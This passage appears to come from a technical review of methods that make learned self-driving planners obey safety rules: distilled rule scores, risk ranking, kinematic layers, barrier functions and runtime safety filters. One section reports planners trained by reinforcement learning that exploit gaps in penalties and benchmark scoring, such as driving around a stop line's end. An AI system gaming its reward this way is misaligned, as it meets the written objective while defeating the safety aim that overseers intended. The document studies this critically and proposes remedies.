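Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, use the PDM rules as a teacher. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the output of another model or program. They sampled 700,000 recorded trajectories and grouped them into 8,192 typical ones. For every training scene, they simulated all 8,192 and recorded how each did on each rule. The network sees only the sensor data and learns to predict those results:

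$$\mathcal L_{kd}=-\sum_{m,i}\Bigl[\hat S_i^m\log S_i^m+(1-\hat S_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\Bigr]$$

$\hat S_i^m$ is the true score of trajectory $i$ on rule $m$, and $S_i^m$ is the network's prediction. On the road, the network predicts the scores for all candidates, and the car takes the one with the lowest cost:

$$-\Bigl(w_1\log S_i^{im}+w_2\log S_i^{NC}+w_3\log S_i^{DAC}+w_4\log\bigl(5S_i^{TTC}+2S_i^{C}+5S_i^{EP}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

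$S_i^{im}$ is the predicted similarity to human driving, and $w_1$ to $w_4$ are weights that Li and colleagues chose by trying many combinations. In the best combinations, the weight on imitation was at most 0.1.

This method learns from thousands of graded alternatives per scene, while plain imitation learns from one recorded path. With the same set of candidates, imitation alone scored 80.9. Learning the rule scores raised this to 83.0, tuning the weights to 85.7, and training on a finer measure of progress to 86.5. More than half of the gain from 83.0 to 86.5 came from tuning the weights, which set how much to trust each prediction, and weights that suit this benchmark may not suit another. A larger version won the first NAVSIM competition.

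In a smaller version with 4,096 candidates, Li and colleagues compared distillation with applying the rules afterwards, using the network's own estimates of where everything was. Applying the rules afterwards raised the imitation score from 79.7 to 79.9, while distillation reached 82.6. That favours training on rules, at least when perception is poor. When they trained the network on the overall PDM score instead of its parts, the result fell to 80.2. A single total doesn't show whether a plan failed because it hit someone or because it left the road.

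### Ranking risks instead of measuring them

Every method so far needs someone to assign a number to danger, but nobody can measure the true risk of a spot on the road. In *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) use hand-written rules only to decide which of two spots is riskier. Their system, DRiF, learns an overhead risk map alongside the planner. Both use the same internal description of the scene, so learning about risk also changes the information the planner receives.

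During training, a program picks 300 points in each scene and looks for three kinds of danger. The worst is a point that the ego vehicle and another road user would reach at the same time. Next comes a point where their paths cross at different times, and last a point that another road user will occupy. A point with a worse kind of danger always ranks higher; within one kind, the program compares the detailed risk scores. The label $y_{ij}$ is +1 if point $i$ is riskier than point $j$ and −1 if it is safer. The network's risk values $\hat r$ then have to respect that order:

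$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma-y_{ij}(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)\bigr)$$

$P$ is the set of compared pairs and $\gamma$ is a margin. Suppose the margin is 1 and the rules rank $i$ above $j$. Predictions of 2.0 and 1.4 give a loss of 0.4, but 2.0 and 0.5 give zero, and so do 200 and 50. The engineer therefore doesn't have to set the scale of the predictions, but still has to choose the order of the three dangers and the thresholds for each.

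Tian and colleagues tested DRiF on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 routes in CARLA. They compared it with TransFuser++, the strongest existing planner in their tests, and gave both planners the last four frames of sensor data. DRiF had a driving score of 88.8, against 85.7 for TransFuser++, and completed 75.9 per cent of routes successfully, against 69.1 per cent. DRiF collided on 35 routes, TransFuser++ on 50, and a rule-based expert on 8.

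When Tian and colleagues trained the network to reproduce the rules' numerical scores instead of their order, the driving score fell to 85.4, about the level of TransFuser++. This is the best evidence for their idea. In another comparison, removing the risk map lowered the score to 62.4, far below TransFuser++, which never had a risk map. Something else probably went wrong in that version, so the drop doesn't measure what the risk labels contribute.

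The benefit also disappeared when the planners received only one frame, with DRiF colliding on 56 routes and TransFuser++ on 45. Risk labels that depend on where other road users are heading may be of little use to a network that cannot detect motion, but Tian and colleagues don't test that explanation. They describe the work as a proof of concept in simulation, with only three sources of risk.

### Planners that exploit the rules

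A planner that trains against a rule learns the rule as the engineer wrote it, including its gaps. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give an example in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained planners by having many copies drive among each other on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They penalised planners for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. When they inspected 110 red-light violations by one planner in the CARLA simulator, they found that in about 16 per cent the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line.

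Most of the other violations came from a mismatch between two definitions. CARLA penalises a car that is still entering the junction when the light turns red, even if it has already crossed the line. But a planner won't necessarily learn to exploit a loophole in a rule. Sisask and colleagues point out that Gigaflow, the earlier system they were trying to reproduce, ran very few red lights with what they believe was a similar penalty.

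In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for such loopholes in the PDM score. The original version of the score gives no weight to driving direction. The researchers built 42 pairs of plans that matched on everything the score measures, except that one plan in each pair drove against the direction of traffic, for an average of 8.8 m. The average difference in score was 0.00002.

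Another comparison covered published planners before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller version of ReCogDrive trains directly on the PDM score, which rose from 86.3 to 90.5. Its compliance with driving direction fell from 98.0 to 96.7 per cent, and its lane-keeping score fell from 86.0 to 80.2. The drop in direction compliance is small, but the reward did not include that behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues found a second gap in how the benchmark executes a plan. The simulated controller smooths the trajectory before the scoring program measures it, so a jagged plan can still score well for comfort. DiffusionDrive's second version, which uses reinforcement learning, scored 90.9 against 88.1 for the first, but its planned heading changes were about three times as erratic. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed these plans on harder test scenes, they removed at least 70 per cent of the erratic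 movement and changed the average score by less than one point.

They also tested whether the gains depend on that controller, using 288 difficult scenes in which the planner replanned every half second. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised the Qwen-Drive planner's score from 69.7 to 83.4. When the simulator instead moved the car exactly as planned, the same training lowered the score from 78.7 to 39.8 and raised the number of road departures from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal. The test with the controller is more realistic, because real cars have controllers. But a planner that relies on one controller to correct its plans may do worse in a car with a different one.

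One planner in the study, NoRD, raised its score from 73.8 to 84.6 and did better on most of the other measures. It improved both with and without the controller. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to its weak starting point, which left plenty of room for real improvement. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of human trajectories, which probably limits how strange its plans can become.

### Closing the loopholes

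The obvious remedy is to add the missing rules. NAVSIM's second version extends the score, which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives as

$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{TL}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{C}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new terms cover driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TL), lane keeping (LK) and consistency of motion between successive plans (EC). In the full test for this version, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought no clear gain for Qwen-Drive or either version of ReCogDrive, while NoRD kept its improvement. The wider score therefore detects much of what the old one missed, but it still has no term for following distance. In the earlier example, the plan that stays 45 m behind would again score higher than the one that drops back.

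Developers can also train on a stricter rule than the one the benchmark uses. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the benchmark score compares a plan with human-rated trajectories only at three and five seconds. A planner could deviate between those times without losing points, so the training reward checks every second from one to five. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) describes training in two stages. The first rewards the PDM score. The second rewards a good endpoint but gives no reward if the plan fails the collision or road check, so a better endpoint can't make up for a crash.

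Another approach is to keep some imitation in the objective. Lu and colleagues warn in *SPACeR* (2025) that planners which only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and they add a reward for driving as a large model of human behaviour would. This reward discourages odd solutions, but it also brings back the competition between imitation and safety that limited ChauffeurNet.

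A learned grader can supplement the written rules. In *DriveReward* (2026), adding two scores from such a grader to the PDM reward raised the closed-loop driving score from 55.0 to 57.1 and the success rate from 25.0 to 27.2 per cent, but comfort fell from 14.8 to 11.4. A learned grader can also have gaps, and these are harder to find than gaps in the written rules, such as a stop line that covers only one lane.

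## The case for building physical limits and rules into the network

Engineers can build a limit into the network's structure so that the network cannot produce a trajectory that breaks it. A training penalty cannot guarantee this. The network also trains with the limit in place, so it learns to make the best forecasts or plans the limit allows. If the limit is applied only after training, the network has no chance to adapt to it.

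### Kinematic decoders

Most predictors output future positions directly, and nothing in their structure prevents a car from jumping sideways between one position and the next. A kinematic decoder outputs driving commands instead, and a simple model of vehicle motion turns them into positions. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, used one in a learned planner that they tested on the streets of San Francisco. For each time step, their network outputs a curvature $k$ (one divided by the turning radius) and a jerk $j$ (the rate at which acceleration changes). The decoder clips these commands to fixed limits and updates the car's state:

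$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+k_t v_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t,\qquad a_{t+1}=a_t+j_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $x$ and $y$ give the car's position, $\theta$ its heading, $v$ its speed and $a$ its acceleration, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step.

Suppose the car is driving straight at 20 m/s, each step lasts half a second, and the limits are 10 m/s³ for jerk and 8 m/s² for acceleration. For two steps, the network outputs a curvature of 0.005 per metre (a radius of 200 m), with a jerk of −15 m/s³ in the first step and −10 m/s³ in the second.

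| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance forward, $x$ | 0 m | 10.00 m | 19.99 m |
| Distance sideways, $y$ | 0 m | 0 m | 0.50 m |
| Heading, $\theta$ | 0 rad | 0.05 rad | 0.10 rad |
| Speed, $v$ | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 17.5 m/s |
| Acceleration, $a$ | 0 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −8 m/s² |

At the first step, the decoder clips the jerk from −15 to −10, so the acceleration falls to −5 m/s². At the second, the jerk is within its limit but would take the acceleration to −10 m/s², so the decoder limits the acceleration to −8 m/s². After a full second, the braking has not yet changed any position. Jerk changes the acceleration, acceleration changes the speed one step later, and speed changes the position a step after that, so no network output can cause a sudden jump in position.

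The update equations are differentiable, so training can compare the resulting positions with a recording and propagate the error back to the commands. The recording doesn't need to include the driver's pedal and steering inputs. Vitelli and colleagues trained on deliberately disturbed paths, as ChauffeurNet did, but they didn't have to smooth those paths first because the decoder's output is smooth anyway.

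When clipping holds a command at its limit, small changes in the original command don't affect the output, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust it. Some designs instead use a smooth function that approaches the limit gradually, which weakens the signal near the limit but doesn't remove it.

### How often forecasts break physical limits

Early evidence for such layers came from *Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), in which Uber's self-driving group trained predictors on 240 hours of driving, with and without a kinematic layer. Without the layer, 26.0 per cent of forecasts included a turn tighter than the vehicle could make, which for a midsize saloon means a radius below about 3 m. The layer eliminated these turns. The position error six seconds ahead was almost the same (4.21 m with the layer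 and 4.25 m without), but the heading error fell from 7.7 to 4.9 degrees.

Most of the impossible turns involved slow or stopping vehicles. Cui and colleagues calculated each heading from the line between one predicted position and the next, and when two positions are centimetres apart, a tiny error changes the heading greatly. This method therefore accounts for part of the 26 per cent, but a version of the network that predicted headings directly still produced impossible turns in 20.7 per cent of forecasts.

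Feasibility alone is easy to achieve. A layer that assumed a constant turning rate and constant acceleration also produced no impossible turns, but its position error was 4.61 m. The layer has to leave the network enough freedom to describe real driving.

Newer predictors also break physical limits. In *TPK*, Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) examined HPTR, a strong predictor, on Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 urban scenes. They counted any vehicle acceleration above 8 m/s² or curvature above 0.3 per metre as infeasible, and set separate limits for pedestrians.

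| Trajectories | Infeasible steps | Trajectories with at least one infeasible step |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 9.3% | 27% |
| HPTR | 17.0% | 88% |
| HPTR with kinematic layers and other changes | 0% | 0% |

Largely the same team reported similar figures in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They found infeasible steps in 89.1 per cent of HPTR's forecasts and in none of their own model's. Both audits tested the same predictor on the same dataset, so other predictors may have quite different rates.

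The recordings are probably part of the problem. Some vehicles in Argoverse 2 appear to accelerate at up to 202 m/s², about 25 times the limit, which must be a tracking error. A network that imitates the recordings learns these errors too.

The kinematic layer makes forecasts less accurate by the usual measure, the average error of the best of six guesses. Baden and colleagues found that, with equal training, adding the layer to HPTR raised this error from 0.82 m to 1.05 m. Abouelazm and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 0.88 m to 1.10 m. Some of the rise comes from scoring forecasts against recordings that break the layer's limits. Even the best possible forecast within those limits would have an average error of about 0.21 m.

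The zeros in these audits hold by construction, and only for the limits in the layer. Both papers cap vehicle curvature at 0.3 per metre, a radius of 3.3 m, at every speed. At 20 m/s, a turn that tight would need a sideways acceleration of

$$v^2k=20^2\times0.3=120\ \text{m/s}^2,$$

about fifteen times what tyres can supply on dry asphalt. A network trained on real driving would rarely output such a turn, but the layer permits it. A limit on tyre grip would be closer to the physics. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, it would allow no turn tighter than about 51 m at this speed, and would leave less room for turning when the car is also braking.

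*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) used that grip limit, together with limits on sideways acceleration and jerk, to test a network that generates motorway manoeuvres for simulation. The network had no built-in physical limits, but for five of six types of manoeuvre its output passed about as often as the recordings it had learned from. A network without a kinematic layer therefore doesn't always produce less plausible motion than its training data. The exception was a vehicle cutting leftwards across several lanes, where the pass rate fell from 84.3 per cent for the recordings to 74.5 per cent for the network's output. Mammen and colleagues suggest that the training data held too few examples of this manoeuvre, although the pass rate didn't fall for the same manoeuvre to the right.

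A physically feasible plan can still be dangerous. The planner built by Vitelli and colleagues kept its kinematic decoder when they switched off the separate fallback layer that checks its plans, but it still collided 91.5 times per 1,000 simulated miles. Preventing those collisions requires rules about other vehicles and the road.

### Traffic rules as formulas

Li, Rosman and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction*, built a layer that takes the forecast of an existing predictor and adjusts it to fit written traffic rules. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a notation that combines inequalities with operators for time, such as $G$ for "always" and $F$ for "eventually". For example, the rule that a vehicle must always stay within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the lane centre is

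$$G_{[0,T]}\,(d_t<\varepsilon),$$

where $d_t$ is the vehicle's distance from the lane centre at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the forecast.

Each rule has a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from breaking the rule, or how badly it breaks it. For the lane rule it is the smallest margin at any time step:

$$r=\min_t\,(\varepsilon-d_t)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 m and a forecast puts the vehicle 0.3 m, 0.6 m and then 1.4 m from the lane centre. The margins are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4 m. The robustness is the smallest margin, −0.4 m, so the forecast breaks the rule. If the rule instead required the vehicle to eventually come within 1 m, the robustness would be the largest margin, 0.7 m. The layer takes the lowest robustness value when rules are joined by "and", and the highest when they are joined by "or".

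The layer then changes the trajectory $s$ in small steps that raise the robustness:

$$s\leftarrow s+\eta\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial s}$$

In the example, only the third position affects the robustness. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, each step moves that position 10 cm towards the lane centre. After five steps it is 0.9 m from the centre, the robustness is 0.1, and the forecast satisfies the rule. In their experiments, Li, Rosman and colleagues replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation so that every position affects the robustness. They also adjusted the vehicle's speed and steering rate rather than its positions, so that the result remained drivable.

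The layer runs a fixed number of steps (the paper gives both 10 and 15) and then outputs the trajectory, even if the robustness is still negative. If it had stopped after three steps in the example, the vehicle would still be 1.1 m from the centre. The layer therefore pushes the trajectory strongly towards obeying the rules but doesn't guarantee that the output obeys them.

Li, Rosman and colleagues tested the layer on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore, with three rules: a vehicle should stay near the lane centre, stay near the original forecast, and hold its speed unless a stop sign, traffic light or pedestrian crossing lies within about 30 m. They trained a predictor called MTP, froze it, and trained the layer on its output. The layer reduced the average displacement error by 5.3 per cent, the average final error by 6 per cent, and the largest final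 error by 27 per cent. It helped more when the forecast was longer or the predictor had less training data, as one would expect if the rules make up for missing examples.

The layer made some good forecasts worse. For a vehicle driving off-centre, it pulled the forecast towards the middle of the lane, although the original forecast had been right. In another scene, the map supplied a left-turning lane for a vehicle turning right, and the layer bent the forecast towards that lane. One likely reason for the overcorrection is that the layer keeps maximising robustness past zero, so it can move a forecast that already obeys the rules.

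Training can loosen a rule that fits badly. In one scene, where a driver was about to change lanes, 20 training steps raised the lane threshold from 0.1 m to 1.32 m, and the corrected forecast then matched the recording better. This is sensible for a predictor, but the threshold then describes what drivers did, and nobody has decided that it is safe. SafeCast's inferred braking limits have the same weakness. None of the three rules concerns other vehicles, and the experiments measure accuracy rather than safety. The robustness value may be more useful for safety than the correction. Li, Rosman and colleagues suggest that a strongly negative value could warn the planner of hazardous behaviour.

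### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives a stronger assurance. It starts from a safety margin $b$ that must never fall below zero, and limits how fast that margin may shrink:

$$\dot b+p\,b\ge 0$$

Here $\dot b$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $p$ is a positive number. If the margin is 9 m and $p$ is 0.5 per second, the margin may shrink by at most 4.5 m per second. The permitted rate falls as the margin shrinks, and once the margin is zero, it may not shrink any further.

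Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, turned this condition into a network layer. In their car-following example, the gap $z$ must be at least the distance the rear car travels in $\varphi=1.8$ seconds. Leaving out a small fixed allowance, the margin is $b=z-\varphi v$. If the rear car's acceleration is $u$ and the front car's speed is $v_f$, the barrier condition becomes

$$\varphi u\le v_f-v+p\,(z-\varphi v).$$

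(Xiao and colleagues print the speed difference with the opposite sign, which looks like a slip.) The earlier layers of the network propose an acceleration $f$, and the barrier layer outputs the permitted acceleration closest to it:

$$\min_u\,(u-f)^2\quad\text{subject to the barrier condition and}\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}$$

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m. The rule requires 36 m, so the margin is 9 m, and with $p=0.5$ the rear car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². The layer reduces a proposed acceleration of 3 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves a proposed 1 m/s² unchanged. If the front car has slowed to 12 m/s, the same formula requires the rear car to brake at 1.9 m/s² or harder. The layer accepts the 45 m gap, although RSS with the earlier settings requires 62.6 m.

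The network also learns the value of $p$ and can change it from moment to moment. With $p=0.1$, the rear car could accelerate at only 0.5 m/s². A low value makes the car react early and gently, while a high value lets it get closer to the limit before reacting. The safety proof holds for any positive $p$ that varies smoothly enough, so training can adjust the driving style without weakening the rule.

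Xiao and colleagues tested the layer in simulated traffic merging, training ten copies of each network. Copies without the layer sometimes broke the 1.8-second rule, while copies with the layer followed it when they learned from a cautious controller. When copies with the layer learned from an optimal controller that drives exactly at the limit, the gap could dip slightly below 1.8 seconds, because the layer enforces the rule at separate moments and the car keeps moving in between.

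Another BarrierNet experiment tested a simulated robot on a larger obstacle than the one it had been trained to steer around. A plain network hit the obstacle. BarrierNet and a network with a barrier filter whose settings did not adapt both avoided it, but BarrierNet stayed closer to the path an expert controller would have taken. This is direct evidence that a network benefits from training with the constraint in place, though the benefit was better driving rather than greater safety, since both versions were safe. Much of that benefit may come from the adjustable $p$, which the filter lacked.

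The layer needs an accurate margin. *BarrierNet* takes positions and speeds as known, whereas *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) concerns driving from camera images, where the system must estimate these values. If the front car is 35 m ahead but the system estimates 45 m, the layer calculates a margin of 9 m when the true margin is −1 m.

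### When no command satisfies every constraint

A kinematic decoder always produces an output, because it can clip each command to a permitted value. A barrier layer has to satisfy several conditions at once, and sometimes no command does. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and a car moving at 5 m/s pulls out 36 m ahead. The margin is exactly zero, so the barrier condition requires

$$u\le\frac{5-20}{1.8}\approx-8.3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

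If the brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², the optimisation has no solution. The safety proof doesn't cover this case, because the definition of a barrier function assumes that some available command always satisfies the condition.

The ego vehicle can still avoid a crash. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 14 m of the 36 m gap to slow to the other car's speed. It would break the 1.8-second rule slightly and briefly, then recover. But a solver that finds no solution returns no command, so engineers have to decide in advance what the car does in that case. They can make it brake as hard as possible, switch to a separate emergency plan, or add a slack variable, which lets the solver break the rule but applies a large penalty to keep the violation as small as possible. With slack, the layer always returns a command, but the rule is no longer a hard constraint.

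Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Differentiable Constraint-Aware Motion Planning Module for Unsupervised Trajectory Optimization*, avoid the problem by solving nothing on the road. Their module takes the target points of an existing planner and outputs acceleration and steering commands, which a motion model turns into a trajectory. During training, each constraint adds a penalty. For the lane boundary it is

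$$\lambda\sum_t\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta g_t}\bigr),\qquad g_t=|d_t|-\Bigl(\frac{w}{2}-\varepsilon\Bigr),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the lane centre, $w$ the lane width, $\varepsilon$ a safety margin and $\beta$ the steepness of the penalty. In a 3.5 m lane with a margin of 0.25 m, the car may deviate by 1.5 m. With $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=1$, a position 1.8 m from the centre costs about 3.05, and a position 1.2 m from it costs about 0.05.

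The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which training raises while adjusting the network to lower the total loss. It rises faster when violations are worse, so engineers don't have to guess how much each rule should count. Training needs only the planner's target points and the map, not recordings of good driving.

Huang and colleagues applied the module to the output of the SparseDrive planner on 6,019 test samples from nuScenes. Collisions fell from 49 to 11 and boundary violations from 17 to 3, but the test was open-loop, and the remaining violations contradict the paper's claim of strict compliance with road boundaries. Only the motion model is built into the network's structure, although Huang and colleagues write of enforcing hard constraints. The safety rules are training penalties, and when they conflict in a new scene, the network outputs whatever compromise it has learned.

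### Hard limits on other people's conduct

Physical limits suit hard layers when the motion model fits the road user, because the layer then removes only impossible forecasts. Baden and colleagues tested how closely a model designed for wheeled vehicles could follow the recorded movements of pedestrians. Even with the best commands at each step, it was off by 0.52 m on average, because people can change direction more abruptly than the model permits. A model that limits only a pedestrian's speed and acceleration came within a fraction of a millimetre. Simple motion models can also fail for a lorry with a trailer or a sliding car.

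A predictor with a hard conduct rule built in cannot forecast that a driver will break the rule, even though drivers can. For example, a predictor built with the 1.8-second rule could never forecast that a van travelling at 20 m/s would close to within 20 m of the car in front, because the rule requires a gap of 36 m. The planner would get no warning of the tailgater, and more training data would not help, because the network could not output the correct forecast.

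Abouelazm and colleagues provide a real example that shows why engineers might accept this drawback. Their predictor uses a map to find the left and right edges of every legal route open to a vehicle. At each point along a route, the network outputs two weights that are never negative and add up to one. The predicted path passes through the weighted average of the two edges, so it stays between them whatever the weights are. If the edges are 7 m apart and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the path runs 2.8 m from the edge with the larger weight.

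To test the design, they bent the roads in 100 scenes into shapes the network had not seen. Plain HPTR's forecasts left the road in 66 per cent of cases, and the new model's in 1 per cent. On left U-turns, which did not appear in the training data, the average error for the best of six guesses fell from 7.42 m to 3.11 m. Across the whole test set, the new model's error was slightly higher than HPTR's, at 0.95 m against 0.88 m. For drivers who stay on the road, the rule helps most where examples are scarce. But the model cannot forecast a driver who mounts the pavement or goes the wrong way down a one-way street. The off-road rate does not measure this loss, because it counts every forecast that leaves the road as a failure.

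Hard conduct rules are easier to defend in a planner, because engineers can decide how the ego vehicle will behave but not how other people will. But a planner that can never leave its lane cannot make the swerves that RSS sometimes requires to avoid a crash. Engineers would have to build exceptions for such cases into the layer. In BarrierNet, they must set the number of constraints before training, so adding an exception later may mean retraining the network.

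## The case for checking trajectories after the model proposes them

A rule in a separate program is easier to change than a rule inside a network. Suppose a regulator decides that the RSS formula should assume the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². An engineer changes one constant in the output check, and from the next plan onwards the car needs a gap of 62.6 m instead of 40.6 m. A planner trained with a penalty on gaps under 40.6 m would have to be retrained and retested.

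The strongest argument for an output check is that people can read it, audit it and update it without retraining the model, and that it applies whatever the model has learned. It also lets engineers write only the simpler rules by hand and leave the difficult judgement to the network. Vitelli and colleagues, who built the planner SafetyNet, point out that nobody has found it easy to write down how a good driver balances comfort, safety and progress. Ruling out collisions and impossible turns takes much less engineering.

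Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, connect this argument to industrial safety standards. They cite estimates that proving an automated car safe by driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, and a retrained network could in principle need those miles again. The standards treat risk as a product of four factors:

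$$\text{risk}=R_{HB}\times P_{E\mid HB}\times P_{C\mid E}\times P_{S\mid C}$$

$R_{HB}$ is how often the system behaves hazardously, $P_{E\mid HB}$ is the chance that this leads to a critical event, $P_{C\mid E}$ is the chance that nothing brings the event under control, and $P_{S\mid C}$ is the chance that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. An output check lowers the factor $P_{C\mid E}$. If it catches 19 of every 20 critical events that would otherwise go uncontrolled, the risk falls to one twentieth without any improvement to the network.

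### Proposer, checker and fallback

Control engineers call such a program a safety filter. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines it as an automatic process that monitors a running system and modifies an intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The learned planner proposes a trajectory, a separate program checks it, and a fallback trajectory is kept ready. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. Deciding when the checker should override the planner is the hard part.

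A safety check has to act before a crash becomes unavoidable. If a car is heading for a wall above a certain speed, no fallback can prevent the crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet. An ideal filter would override only actions that take the car out of the set of states from which it can still stay safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing this set exactly is too slow for a system as complicated as a car in traffic. Practical checks therefore use simpler tests.

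How well a simple check works depends on the fallback it triggers. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner of Dauner and colleagues, has a two-second collision check that triggers an emergency stop. As *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the check runs only below 5 m/s, and the emergency stop brakes gently, at 4.05 m/s². *Mosaic* applies the check at all speeds and raises the braking to 8 m/s².

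The running example shows why the two changes should be made together. Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m apart, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle's planner wrongly keeps its speed, and the check assumes at each moment that the front car will hold its current speed. The check accepts every plan for the first 1.9 seconds. Then, with the gap down to 30.5 m, it predicts a collision within two seconds. The front car will roll another 1.4 m, so the ego vehicle has 31.9 m to stop. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 25 m and stops in time, but at 4.05 m/s² it needs 49.4 m and crashes.

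Le Large and colleagues tested the stricter check on 1,118 nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner based on FlowDrive each caused 25 collisions with their original checks. When both used the stricter check, they caused 17 and 15, and neither needed retraining. When the researchers ran both planners together and followed the better plan at each step, the car caused 16 collisions with the check and 40 without it.

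### SafetyNet's fallback layer

SafetyNet, from 2021, is an early system of this kind that engineers tried on public roads. Vitelli and colleagues, at Toyota's Woven Planet, trained a planner on 300 hours of human driving and added a "fallback layer" that tests each trajectory in three ways:

- **Dynamics.** Acceleration, jerk, curvature and the rate of steering must stay within limits that the team derived from tests of the real vehicle. Most of these limits are tighter than the vehicle requires, for comfort.
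- **Legality.** The car must not run a stop sign or a red light, violate another driver's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- **Collision.** The planned positions must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users. The layer also tests the distance ahead, the time to collision and the headway, which is the gap divided by the car's speed.

If the trajectory passes every test, the car follows it unchanged. Otherwise the layer generates substitutes aligned with the lane, which hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It puts them through the same tests and picks the acceptable one closest to the original plan $\bar\tau$:

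$$\tau=\underset{\tau^i}{\arg\min}\;\lVert\bar\tau-\tau^i\rVert_2$$

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m behind a car that has slowed to 12 m/s, and the safety layer requires a headway of at least one second. A plan to hold 20 m/s for four seconds fails because it would shrink the gap to 13 m, a headway of 0.65 seconds. Slowing at 2 m/s² passes, and so does an emergency stop. Slowing at 2 m/s² ends 16 m short of the original plan's endpoint and the emergency stop ends 55 m short, so the layer chooses the gentler braking because it is closer to the original plan.

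Vitelli and colleagues compared the planner with and without the layer in closed-loop simulation. The other road users kept to their recorded paths but could brake to avoid the ego vehicle.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Discomfort braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passiveness | 213.9 | 277.0 |

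A collision here includes passing within 5 cm of a road user, an obstacle or the road boundary. Passiveness means the car is behind the human driver's recorded position and at least 5 m/s slower.

The 95 per cent fall in collisions is large partly because the planner was so poor by current standards. A more lasting result is that the layer kept the collision rate near zero for every version of the planner, even those trained on as little as five hours of driving. Versions trained on less than 50 hours drove erratically and collided far more often when the layer was removed. This is good evidence that a check can work whatever the model has learned.

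The engineers also learned from the rejections what was wrong with the network. It cut corners and treated buses as car-sized. Even with the kinematic decoder, abrupt steering was among the main reasons for rejection. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that runtime filters can mask a planner's weaknesses. This can happen if a team checks only the final collision rate, but a log of rejections with reasons makes the weaknesses easier to find.

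Vitelli and colleagues then drove the system for more than 150 miles in central San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. The fallback layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time. The researchers do not report how many collisions or safety-driver takeovers occurred. At the simulated rate, 150 miles would produce about 0.7 collisions, so the drive was too short to test that rate even with a collision count.

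The claim that the separate program can be small also needs qualifying, because a hand-written planner drove the car through a busy city 7.9 per cent of the time, or about one minute in thirteen. The tests may be short, but a fallback that drives this often has to be a reasonably good planner itself.

### Errors in the forecast

The collision test compares the plan with forecasts of how other road users will move. In SafetyNet, a separate prediction module made these forecasts. If the module wrongly forecasts that an oncoming car will keep its speed, the check may accept a dangerous plan.

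Vitelli and colleagues describe one such failure in simulation. An accepted plan had brought the ego vehicle close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about distance from the lane boundary, and it didn't allow fully for uncertainty in the forecast. By the time it intervened, the fallback trajectory could not leave a comfortable space between the two vehicles. A rule about the lane boundary would be easy to add, but allowing for more uncertainty is harder because, with wider margins around every forecast, the layer would also reject more good plans.

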